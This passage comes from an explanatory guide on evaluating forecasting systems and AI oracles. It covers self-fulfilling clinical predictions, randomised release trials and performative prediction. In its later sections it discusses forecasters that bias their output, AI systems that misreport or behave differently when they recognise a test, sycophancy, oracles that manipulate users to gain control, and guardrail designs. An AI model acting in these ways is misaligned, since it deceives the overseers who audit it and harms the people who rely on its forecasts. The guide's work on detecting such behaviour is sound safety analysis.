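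The problem remains if the developer adds the new data to the old data instead of replacing the old data. If the developer starts with one year of untreated patients and adds an equal number of patients each year, the forecast soon alternates between 30% and slightly less, so the group gets the treatment about every other year. Recalibration has the same problem because it also adjusts the forecasts to frequencies that the treatment has changed.

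### How a harmful model keeps its good score

A self-fulfilling forecast is harder to detect, because the usual checks may show that the model works well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed analysis. Its main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease, to relieve their symptoms. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for patients with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to it, so the centre now withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

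With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, the result looks like this:

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive after six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive after six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUROC rises because survival now differs more between the two groups. A calibration check would reveal a problem at first, since the model forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But if the developer then retrains the model, it will forecast 20% and be perfectly calibrated, while these patients still go without treatment.

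Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention a real practice with the same structure, in which doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Whether these scores do harm depends on how much the withheld treatment would have helped.

The mathematical results assume two groups of patients, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. Before the model is in use, either everyone gets the treatment or nobody does. Afterwards, only the group with the higher forecast gets it, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUROC then stays the same or rises if the treatment does not make the forecast event less likely in either group. In the radiotherapy example the event is survival, so any treatment that never shortens life meets this condition.

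Only one group's treatment changes in this setting, so a change in AUROC shows whether that group now does better or worse:

| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| patients with a good outlook | everyone | the model did harm | the model helped |
| patients with a good outlook | nobody | the model helped | the model did harm |
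| patients at high risk | everyone | the model helped | the model did harm |
| patients at high risk | nobody | the model did harm | the model helped |

The patients in the retraining trap belong in the last row. Suppose the hospital also has an equally large group with a 10% risk, which never gets the treatment. Once the hospital starts treating the high-risk group, that group's complication rate falls from 40% to 20%, and the model's AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If the hospital withdrew the model because of the lower AUROC, it would lose a model that is helping patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect might partly explain a poor result for a widely used sepsis model in 2021. That explanation holds only if doctors acted on the model's scores during the study, which an assessor would have to check first.

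The conditions for harm do not include the model's accuracy on past patients, so even an excellent backtest does not rule out harm. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, the AUROC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking models that hospitals have already introduced without a proper trial. Before introducing a model, most hospitals treated some patients and not others. The results do not cover this situation, continuous risk factors, or doctors who don't follow a threshold.

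### Why unchanged calibration is a warning sign

Calibration gives a stranger result. If a model was calibrated on past patients and is still calibrated once doctors act on it, then using it did not change how often the event happens in either group. The proof is short. A calibrated forecast for a group equals the frequency of the event under the old treatment. If it is still calibrated afterwards, it also equals the frequency under the new treatment, so the two frequencies are the same. For each group,

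change in frequency = change in treatment × effect of treatment

and this is zero only if the treatment did not change or had no effect.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues go too far in concluding that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, because a model can be useful without changing the event it forecasts. If the cancer centre had withdrawn radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, whom it did not help, survival would have stayed the same in both groups and the forecasts would have remained calibrated. But 100 patients would have avoided the side effects.

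The result is also weaker for models with many risk factors, because the proof in van Amsterdam and colleagues' 2023 preprint requires each group to have its own score. When different kinds of patients share a score of 40%, a treatment could help some and harm others while the average stays at 40%. An assessor who finds calibration unchanged should therefore ask whether anyone acts on the forecasts and, if so, look at subgroups and side effects.

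The experts who commented for the Science Media Centre when the paper appeared largely agreed with it. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, called for randomised trials, but said that such models were not yet widely used in the British health service. He also thought the problem was less serious for diagnostic tools, whose results usually feed into existing procedures. Peter Bannister of the Institution of Engineering and Technology wanted assessors to judge AI by patients' overall health outcomes. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, guidance from the American and European medicines regulators on monitoring after approval still focused on predictive performance.

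### Measuring what release does

A silent trial tests accuracy under existing care, but it can't show what will happen when staff see the forecasts. Comparing outcomes before and after staff start seeing them is a weak way to find out, because other things also change, such as staffing or the severity of the flu season.

**Randomised release.** Whenever the system would raise an alarm, a computer decides at random whether the staff see it, and the log records the alarm either way. With 1,000 alarms for patients whose forecast risk is 40%, the result might be:

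| | Alarm shown | Alarm withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Patients with the complication | 100 (20%) | 200 (40%) |

Of the patients whose alarms were withheld, 40% had complications, which shows that the forecast was right. The difference between the columns shows that releasing the forecast prevents 20 complications per 100 alarms. The naive auditor saw only the left column. Doctors still treat patients on their own judgement when an alarm is withheld, so the 40% is the risk under usual care. The developer can safely use these cases to retrain a model that is meant to forecast that risk.

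Smaller effects require more patients to detect. With 80% power, detecting a fall from 40% to 20% requires about 80 patients in each column, while detecting a fall from 40% to 36% requires about 2,300 in each.

Staff who see some alarms may learn from them and treat other patients differently, which makes the two columns more alike. The usual remedy is to randomise whole wards or hospitals. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best experiment for showing that a model is safe to use is a trial of this kind, which gives only some randomly chosen caregivers access to the model. Such a trial needs more patients than one that randomises individual patients, because patients in the same ward resemble each other. With 20 wards of 50 patients and a correlation of 0.05 within wards, 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

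**Comparing cases around the threshold.** If the hospital already uses the system and nobody wants to withhold alarms, the assessor can use the threshold as a natural experiment. Patients with scores of 29% and 31% are nearly the same, but only those with 31% get the treatment. Suppose 29% of patients just below the threshold have the complication, compared with 16% of those just above it. The treatment then seems to prevent about 13 complications per 100 patients. If doctors treat only 60% of patients just above the threshold and 10% of those just below it, the assessor divides the difference in complication rates by 0.5, the difference in treatment rates. The result estimates the effect on patients whose treatment depended on the threshold.

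This method fails if staff can push a patient over the threshold, for example by repeating a measurement until the score is high enough. It also fails if something else changes at the same score, such as an automatic transfer to another ward. Even a sound result applies only to patients near the threshold, so it does not show how well the treatment works for patients with a risk of 80%.

**Forecasting the risk under each treatment.** A model can also give two causal forecasts, one with the treatment and one without. For the cancer centre, forecast survival would be 60% with or without treatment for slow-growing tumours, and 40% with treatment and 20% without for fast-growing ones. The centre could then see who benefits. Such a model also avoids the retraining trap, because the hospital's forecast without treatment stays at 40% when it starts treating people.

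The data are hard to obtain. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that developers build most prediction models from records that include patients who already had the treatment in question. A forecast from such records describes a mixture of treated and untreated patients. To separate the two, developers need either large randomised trials with detailed information about each patient, or records of everything that influenced the doctors' choices. It is hard to verify that records are this complete. If doctors mainly treated frail patients and nobody recorded frailty, the treatment would look worse than it is, like the evacuations before severe storms. Forecasts of this kind therefore need a randomised trial too, at least for the most important decisions.

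Randomised release is the most reliable of these methods and should come first whenever it is acceptable. The threshold comparison is a good way to monitor a system afterwards.

### When withholding a warning is acceptable

Randomised release means deliberately not telling some people, chosen at random, about a danger that the system has forecast. The main argument for it is that nobody yet knows whether the alarms help. The radiotherapy example shows that releasing an accurate forecast can kill people, so releasing forecasts to everyone without a trial could also harm people, and we would not learn whether the alarms help. Patients whose alarms are withheld get the same care they would have received without the system.

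This argument has limits, and the assessor should write them into the plan before the trial:

- The trial has to come before the system is in general use. Once staff rely on the alarms and have stopped making some of their own checks, patients without an alarm get worse care than before.
- There must be real doubt that release does more good than harm. If earlier trials have settled the question, withholding is wrong.
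- An independent committee, which sees the results as they arrive, can stop the trial. If the patients with alarms are clearly doing better, everyone should get them.
- Some alarms are always released. For example, the plan might exempt scores above 80%, or have a doctor outside the trial review them.

Ethics committees also have to decide whether patients must consent individually, which is hardly possible when a whole ward takes part.

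When a flood office expects a dangerous flood, it can't choose at random which villages to warn, but it can randomise details of a warning that everyone receives, such as the wording or whether a text message follows the siren. It can also introduce a new system one district at a time, in random order, and compare the districts that have it with those still waiting, which keep their existing warnings.

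### Which forecast to issue

Some forecasts reach everyone at once, so they cannot be withheld from anyone. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and how much money and effort she and they put in will depend on it. If the oracle announces either 10% or 90%, the chance of success will match the announcement. An announcement of 80% would also match, but it would be unstable, because a slightly lower figure would start a decline towards 10%.

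Each of these three answers is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after people have read it:

P(event, given what is known and that the oracle announces *p*) = *p*

Letting the oracle choose among them is risky. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives an example involving share prices. A trusted system forecasts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, the forecast drives the company into bankruptcy, and the system receives a perfect score for accuracy. A system might not exploit such an opportunity, but it would still need a rule for choosing its answer, and researchers have proposed three.

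#### The forecast for a world in which nobody reads it

The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, works as follows:

1. The oracle writes down its forecast.
2. With a small probability, a random mechanism erases the forecast, so that no human ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and gives the oracle a proper score.
3. Otherwise the oracle gets a score of zero, whatever it wrote, and is off before anyone reads the forecast.

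The oracle is rewarded only for forecasts that are erased before anyone reads them, so its best strategy is to forecast what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Influencing readers does not increase its reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, the network learned to forecast 6. When people read that forecast, the profit became 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero only for forecasts that were erased before anyone read them.

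This is a form of randomised release in which only the withheld forecasts are scored. As with other randomised release, users sometimes have to manage without a forecast. If the mechanism erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle can learn from only about one question in a hundred. The method also requires that users not ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is erased, because the first oracle would then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer.

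*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) avoids real erasures by having the oracle plan for an imagined world in which its users see a blank screen. But if no one has ever seen a blank screen, the oracle has no direct evidence of how people would react to one. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, because that answer told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

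Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. Once the founder has read it, the assumption that nobody would read it is false, and she knew it would be false when she asked. This is a good objection if she wants to know what will happen, but it is much weaker for warnings. A doctor deciding on a treatment or a mayor deciding on an evacuation needs to know the risk if nobody reacts to the forecast. Holtman makes the related point that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prevent themselves from coming true.

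#### The forecast that stays true

A self-consistent forecast answers Heitzig's objection. In the company example it is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A developer could find it by announcing a forecast, using the observed result as the next forecast, and repeating. Starting from 6, this gives 7.8, then 8.9, and eventually approaches 10.5. Researchers who study performative prediction call this limit a performatively stable point.

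In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved that at least one self-consistent forecast exists if the outcome changes smoothly with the announcement. A strict treatment threshold breaks this condition. In the retraining trap, announcing a risk of 30% or more leads to an actual risk of 20%, and announcing a lower risk leads to an actual risk of 40%, so every possible forecast is wrong. The start-up example has the opposite problem, which is too many self-consistent forecasts.

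A forecast that remains accurate after it is announced may also lead to worse outcomes than an inaccurate one. Suppose doctors treat no patients when the forecast risk of complications is 20%, half of them when it is 30%, and all of them when it is 40%. Announcing 30% then leads to complications in exactly 30% of patients, while announcing 40% would have reduced that to 20%. A developer who retrains the model until its forecasts match the outcomes is aiming for the 30% forecast, which leaves one more patient in ten with complications than the 40% forecast would.

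#### A set of forecasts

Heitzig wants to leave the oracle no choice in what it reports. The oracle reports a set of numbers, which a fixed rule determines, instead of a single number. A simple rule would require only that the chance of success, after people read the set, lies within the set. But "10%" alone and "90%" alone both meet this requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose. The set "anything from 0% to 100%" also always meets it.

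Heitzig's stricter condition allows for readers who might act on any part of the set as though it were the whole answer. The set must contain every chance of success that could result from this, and nothing else. The oracle can build the smallest such set step by step. It starts with the chance of success if it gave no answer, then adds the chance if it announced that number. It keeps adding the chances that would result from announcing each combination of the numbers so far, until nothing new appears. If this would take infinitely many steps, the oracle has to round. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set exists, because enlarging a set never removes a possible reaction.

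For the start-up, Heitzig assumes that the chance of success is 40% if the oracle stays silent, and that vague answers unsettle the founder. Announcing 40% would lower the chance to 31%, and announcing 31% would lower it further, so repeating this step moves the forecast down towards 10%. The result is a range from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered single values up to 40%. A variant that includes every self-consistent forecast gives 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be much use.

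The rule also applies to the other two examples. In the company example, we assume that investors react to the middle of a range and that the oracle reports a range without gaps.

| | Patients with a 30% treatment threshold | Company profit | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast if nobody reads it | 40% | 6 | 40% |
| What happens if the oracle announces that | 20% | 7.8 | 31% |
| Self-consistent forecasts | none | 10.5 | 10%, 80%, 90% |
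| Smallest set | 20% and 40% | 6 to 10.5 | 10% to 26%, and single values up to 40% |

For the patients, the set is the risk with treatment and the risk without it. These are the right numbers, but a doctor would also need to know which is which. A model that forecasts the risk under each treatment provides this directly.

Heitzig's proposal is still purely theoretical. To apply it, an oracle would have to know how people would react to every answer it might give, but it only observes their reaction to the answer it actually gives. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. The result also depends heavily on what would happen without an answer. If the start-up's chance had been 85% instead of 40%, the process would have moved towards 90%.

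For most safety-critical decisions, the best starting point is a forecast that assumes no one reacts to it, together with a forecast for each action the user could take. Self-consistent forecasts suit planners who must deal with a reaction they can't control, such as a hospital that needs to know how many people will arrive after a public health warning.

If several self-consistent forecasts exist, the one the oracle issues affects the outcome. Suppose announcing a 5% chance of a bank run would make the actual chance 5%, and announcing 90% would make it 90%. Bengio and colleagues would let people fix the rule for such cases in advance and open it to audit. One option they suggest is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. Heitzig's rule involves less judgement, but it could lead to the bank run if the public was already nervous. A central bank would do better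 to choose the 5% openly, under a rule that others can inspect.

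## Forecasters that may have aims of their own

Most of the checks so far assume that a forecaster reports its best estimate. A proper score encourages this only if the forecaster has nothing to gain from its forecast besides a good score. A company that earns money whenever its clients act on a forecast has a reason to bias it, and an AI system could learn a similar tendency in training.

### Calibrated forecasts that steer the user

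Suppose the risk that a building site floods is 20% on half the days and 60% on the rest. The site manager rents pumps whenever the forecast is at least 35%. The company that sells him the forecasts also rents him the pumps. It knows each day's true risk but forecasts 40% every day.

| | Honest forecasts | Always 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast on low-risk days | 20% | 40% |
| Forecast on high-risk days | 60% | 40% |
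| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Days on which the manager rents pumps | every second day | every day |

The site floods on 40% of days, so the company's forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But the manager rents pumps twice as often as he would if the forecasts were honest.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) models a forecaster that knows the true probabilities and a user who trusts its forecasts as long as its record is calibrated. If the long-run statistics of the events are stable, the forecaster can give the same forecast on days with different risks, provided that the forecast equals their average risk, but it can't exaggerate the differences between days. The pump company can therefore say 40% every day, but it can't say 10% on some days and 70% on others.

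In one of their examples, a financial platform knows that the chance of a good market is 5% on half the days and 95% on the rest. Vague forecasts keep users on the site longer because users keep looking for information, but precise forecasts improve the platform's reputation. Depending on how much the platform values time on the site and reputation, its most profitable calibrated forecasts can be 15% and 85%. To keep these forecasts calibrated, it has to forecast 85% on one in nine of the days when the true chance is 5%, and 15% on one in nine of the days when it is 95%.

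The platform's Brier score would be 0.128, compared with 0.048 for honest forecasts. Always forecasting the base rate of 50% would score 0.25. Measured against that baseline, the platform's skill score is 49%, while honest forecasts would reach 81%. An assessor who did not know that 81% was possible might well be satisfied with 49%. Persistence would be a better baseline here, because the market in this example stays in the same state from one day to the next 95% of the time, so anyone who knows today's state can match the honest forecasts.

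An assessor can also detect blurring by comparing the company with the regional flood service using cross-calibration, which groups the cases by both forecasters' forecasts at once. The comparison does not prove bad intent, because the company may lack the service's information. If only the company has the relevant sensor, the record alone can't reveal the blurring, and the assessor needs access to the sensor data or the model itself.

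A contract can also reduce the incentive to mislead. Suppose it deducts $1,000 times the Brier penalty from the company's fee, and the company earns $50 from each day's pump rental. Raising a 20% forecast to 35% costs the company (0.35 − 0.20)² × $1,000, or $22.50 on average, so it would still profit from misleading the manager. If the contract also requires calibration, the company has to give the 35% forecast on some of the 60% days as well. This raises the cost to $60 for each extra rental, which is more than the $50 the rental earns. Misleading the manager would still be profitable if each rental earned more than $60, so a buyer should ask what else the vendor earns from the client's decisions. Jain and Perchet leave open which tests would make honest forecasting the best strategy.

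Users who ignore calibration and repeat whatever worked best after similar forecasts can do even worse. In another of Jain and Perchet's examples, the forecaster uses the labels "low" and "high" correctly for half the period and then swaps them. Because the user takes time to notice, the forecaster's average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.5. Checking calibration on only the recent forecasts would reveal the swap much sooner than checking it on the whole record.

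### What a good record shows about honesty

Some decisions depend on forecasts that nobody can score in time, such as the chance that a dam will fail before 2045. Even if a system has accurately answered thousands of questions about the next month, it may not report its best estimate about the dam. A system that always reports its best estimate would have the same record on checkable questions as one that does so only when someone will be able to check. An assessor who initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a system is of the second kind should therefore still think so after ten thousand accurate forecasts.

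A system could behave this way without a hidden plan. Developers can train it with a proper scoring rule on questions whose outcomes are known, but for other questions they may rely on people's ratings of the answers. Bengio and colleagues note that training on human feedback rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them. They cite research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. A model trained in both ways might give a dam's owner its best estimate of next week's river level but a comforting figure for 2045.

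The record is even weaker evidence if the system can recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. Suppose a system misreports one answer in 100 in real use, and the assessor can spot every misreport. A test of 300 questions then has a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the system recognises nine test questions in ten and answers those honestly, the assessor needs 3,000 questions for the same chance, and if it recognises all of them, no number of questions is enough.

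The best remedy is to remove the difference between testing and use. The flood office can log every answer the system gives in daily work, then choose at random which ones to examine. Because the choice comes after the answer, nothing in a question can reveal that it belongs to the test. For river levels, the office can score every forecast. Live questions rule out memorised answers, but a special format or account can still reveal that they are a test.

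Misreports are also hard to spot, because one outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. Hidden questions help most if the assessor knows the correct probability. For instance, the office could describe a simulated river, run the simulation thousands of times, and find that the river floods in 12% of runs. If the system has all the relevant information and answers 40%, the assessor can tell from that one answer that the system is wrong, but not whether the error was deliberate.

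These measures do not fully cover the dam example. A system can tell a question about 2045 from one about Friday, so it could treat the two differently without knowing whether it is being tested. Random checks also tend to miss rare questions with high stakes. If one question in 10,000 concerns an evacuation, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one, so the assessor should examine every evacuation question. Milestones and consistency checks make it harder to misreport distant risks, but dishonest answers can also be consistent with each other. The remaining evidence has to come from how developers built and trained the system, which research on oracles addresses.

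### From confined oracles to pure predictors

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is an influential early analysis of oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. The hope was that this restriction would leave them little power to do harm. The paper raised the objection that a sufficiently capable oracle with its own goals could choose answers that lead people to give it more control.

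Armstrong and O'Rourke responded with two designs. One is the counterfactual oracle, which earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. The other can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. For example, it might receive a list of companies and name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward depends on how high that company ranks. Even an oracle that aimed to escape could not send a message that would help it, because the list contains none.

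This design needs two further safeguards:

- The reward must depend on the current answer alone. Otherwise the oracle might give a series of answers that are harmless one by one but dangerous together.
- Two oracles must not answer parts of the same question unless someone can check and reward the first part before asking for the second. If each can choose from 32 safe answers, together they can produce 1,024 combinations, which nobody may have checked.

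The main drawback is that even the shortest lists can contain harmful answers. A flood office needs an oracle that can answer "no flood", and people could die if that answer is false. Restricting the list prevents elaborate manipulation but doesn't make the oracle honest. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against using this design for self-fulfilling forecasts. Frequent use weakens the restriction. A single forecast in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, but a day of hourly forecasts has more possible combinations than anyone could check.

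With large language models, researchers began to consider systems that might have no goals to restrain. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a model trained to continue text as a predictor of what its data sources would contain. Users could describe a situation in which people do excellent work, such as research on AI safety, and ask the model to predict the result. If the model is only a predictor, it has no reason to try to influence anyone.

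However, such a model predicts observations rather than facts. Hubinger and colleagues compare its training data to a camera. If a thief puts a picture of a diamond in front of the camera and takes the real one, a perfect prediction of the camera's view still shows a diamond. Similarly, if a flood office asks for a prediction of next month's dam inspection report, the prediction may be accurate even if the inspectors overlook a crack.

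Their more serious objection is that the model may predict the work of another AI. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game most likely came from two exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from an AI. Likewise, if users ask for research far better than people normally produce, the model may infer that an AI wrote it. If the model expects that AI to be malign, an accurate prediction of its work will be manipulative text. This can happen even if the model has no bad intentions or superhuman ability, just as a person with neither would give dangerous advice if they imitated a malign AI.

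Hubinger and colleagues therefore propose asking only for predictions of human work in situations without advanced AI. They still regard careful use of predictors as the safest known way to get slightly superhuman work from such models. But they are unsure whether models that developers have trained further on human feedback are pure predictors, so a buyer can't assume that a commercial language model is one.

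### How the Scientist AI predictor would work

Bengio and colleagues propose an honest predictor as the central part of a design called Scientist AI. Training should bring the predictor's answers close to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from broad starting assumptions and the training data.

**Facts and reported claims.** Before training, a preparation step turns each source into statements that are true as written. Direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that someone made a claim. If a newspaper writes that a dam is safe, the training data include the statement that the newspaper wrote this on a certain date, which is true whether or not the dam is safe.

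The predictor treats the safety of the dam as an unknown and estimates it. A second component, the Explainer, proposes explanations for the newspaper's statement, one of which must be that the dam really is safe. Users can then ask about the dam itself rather than what an engineer would write about it. This also answers part of Hubinger and colleagues' objection, because the predictor would treat a manipulative text by an AI only as a claim and could give it a low probability of being true.

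The approach works only if the predictor learns what "the dam is safe" means from data that consist mostly of people's claims about the dam. Bengio and colleagues argue that it will, because one fact about the dam can explain inspection reports, repair bills and news in several languages more simply than a separate explanation for each. They describe this as an assumption that needs testing. It is plausible where the data include measurements, but less convincing for subjects on which everyone repeats the same unverified claim.

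The training process must not reward or select a predictor for what its answers cause. The predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Later observations can go into the data for a new training run as ordinary records.

This rule forbids some common practices, such as developers choosing between two versions by comparing the accuracy of their released forecasts. A version that made its forecasts come true would have an advantage. Buyers who select systems this way create the same incentive to influence outcomes. A silent trial largely avoids this problem because hidden forecasts can't influence the outcome.

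Bengio and colleagues illustrate the danger with a number that starts at zero and moves one step up or down each turn. When the predictor announces a chance between 25% and 75% that the next step will be up, that becomes the true chance. A predictor could announce 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and they would keep the number close to 10.

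Bengio and colleagues' formal condition is designed to rule this out. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them must make no difference. Up and down are mirror images here, so a predictor that meets the condition can't favour 10 over −10. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. They require the condition only of the training process, because any real predictor will have some lopsided errors, and they acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify from outside.

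**A guardrail that withholds answers.** The designers specify a harm, such as a bank run. Before releasing an answer, a separate program queries the predictor for the probability of the harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. The program withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of the harm by at least a set limit. For example, a rise in risk from 1% to 1.5% increases the log odds by 0.41, so a program with a limit of 0.3 would withhold the answer.

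The guardrail is designed for situations where silence is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that other situations, such as flood warnings, need a separate analysis. If the predictor wrongly forecast that a flood warning would cause a deadly panic, the guardrail would keep the warning from residents, so the office would need another source of warnings.

### What the safety theorem bounds

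The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that underestimated them could get dangerous answers past it. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to show that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Their theorem states that, at every stage of training,

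chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose untrained, randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If *C* were a billion, the limit would be 100%, which is uninformative.

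The proof is short. After training, the share of dangerous predictors in each group is at most *C* times what it was before, and therefore at most *C* × *R*. The average over all groups is then also at most *C* × *R*. Whether this bound is useful depends almost entirely on whether *C* and *R* are small, and nobody can calculate either directly.

*R* may be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a mental-health chatbot could gradually harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

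They offer this number only as an illustration, and the independence it assumes is doubtful. A single misconception, such as the belief that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors, which would make the share 1%. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect the training score. They also restrict the argument to harms that one wrong answer is unlikely to cause. But in safety-critical forecasting, one wrong answer can cause many of the harms, such as when a forecast misses a flood.

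The case for a small *C* is that training never rewards harmful consequences, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It might still favour them by accident, if they share some feature that training does reward. The theorem assumes a limit on this effect rather than proving one.

Researchers could test part of the argument by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores. The search could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many, but it could not confirm the claim. Randomly sampling untrained networks would help little because they almost never predict well, and the argument is about groups of accurate predictors.

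For readers who doubt the assumption about *C*, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior, and the system is then as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. Concluding that the system is safe also requires assuming that the posterior would be safe behind that guardrail, and it may not be, because small risks can add up. If each of 500 answers raised the log odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects accumulated, the odds would rise almost 150-fold, although a guardrail with a limit of 0.3 would let every answer through.

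### What the argument leaves out

The safety argument covers only harm from a predictor's own hidden aims, or from errors that have the same effect. It excludes several other sources of harm:

- honest mistakes due to too little data or computation;
- people who misuse honest answers;
- hostile questions, and data that someone has selected to produce a harmful result;
- systems that use the predictor to take actions, and several predictors that interact.

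The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimate rather than by what would happen. If the training data contain no sign that a type of dam is prone to sudden failure, the posterior will underestimate the risk, and a predictor that repeats this error still counts as safe. For a flood office or hospital, mistakes like this are a more immediate concern than hidden aims. The kidney model, for example, failed on a new image format, and a proof of honesty would not have prevented that.

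Another gap is that a model may not report all the information it has. Bengio and colleagues reduce this gap by making the Explainer state its reasons in words, which the predictor then checks for consistency. They acknowledge that a model could still hold information in a form it can't put into words.

The data-preparation step is also only a list of requirements, with no method for meeting them. Someone would have to decide whether each of billions of sentences is a measurement or a claim, and a faulty gauge reading entered as fact would distort the predictor's forecasts. The design rules out starting from an existing language model, so developers would have to train a new one on the converted data. Bengio and colleagues leave empirical validation to future work. For now, their argument is a reason to fund experiments, but it gives buyers no evidence that an existing forecaster is honest.

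They do suggest some tests that assessors could already adapt for language-model forecasters. One uses pairs of otherwise identical questions, where one asks about a fact and the other about a claim. An assessor might ask how likely it is that a dam has a serious defect, and then how likely it is that the owner's next report will mention one. If the owner has a history of hiding defects, the first probability should be clearly higher. A system that gives the same answer to both may be predicting what people will write about the dam rather than its condition.

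## Using forecasts in human decisions

Users need a rule for turning even an honest, well-calibrated forecast into a decision, because the right decision also depends on what is at stake. A 10% chance of flooding may be a good reason to evacuate a care home but a poor reason to cancel a football match. The assessor also has to find out whether people make better decisions when they see the forecast.

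### When a probability justifies acting

Suppose that moving the residents of the riverside care home costs $20,000, and that a flood with the residents still inside would do harm that the managers value at $500,000. If they move the residents, they pay $20,000 whether or not the river floods. If they don't, their expected loss is the probability of a flood times $500,000. Moving the residents is the better choice if

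probability > cost of acting ÷ loss avoided

The threshold here is $20,000 ÷ $500,000, or 4%. The $500,000 includes only the loss that acting would avoid. If the warning comes so late that staff can move only a third of the residents at the same cost, the avoided loss falls to about $167,000 and the threshold rises to 12%.

Many people dislike putting a price on such harm, but they can instead decide how many needless evacuations they would accept for each necessary one. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which means the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. The care home's 4% threshold means accepting up to 24 needless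 evacuations for each necessary one.

The threshold also depends on how well the action works. In another of their examples, a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. Treatment is worthwhile only if the heart attack risk is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

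The rule works only if the forecast is calibrated near the threshold, so current language-model forecasters are poorly suited to a threshold as low as 4%. The rule also leaves out the option to wait. If the managers will get a better forecast in three hours and can still move everyone then, waiting may be the best choice even if the current forecast is 6%.

### Why most alarms for rare events are false

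Many systems show users an alarm instead of a probability. How often an alarm is right depends on three figures: the prevalence (the share of patients who have or will get the condition), the sensitivity (the share of those patients whom the system flags) and the specificity (the share of all other patients whom it doesn't flag). With a prevalence of 5%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, 1,000 patients divide as follows:

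| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 143 | 183 |
| No alarm | 10 | 807 | 817 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

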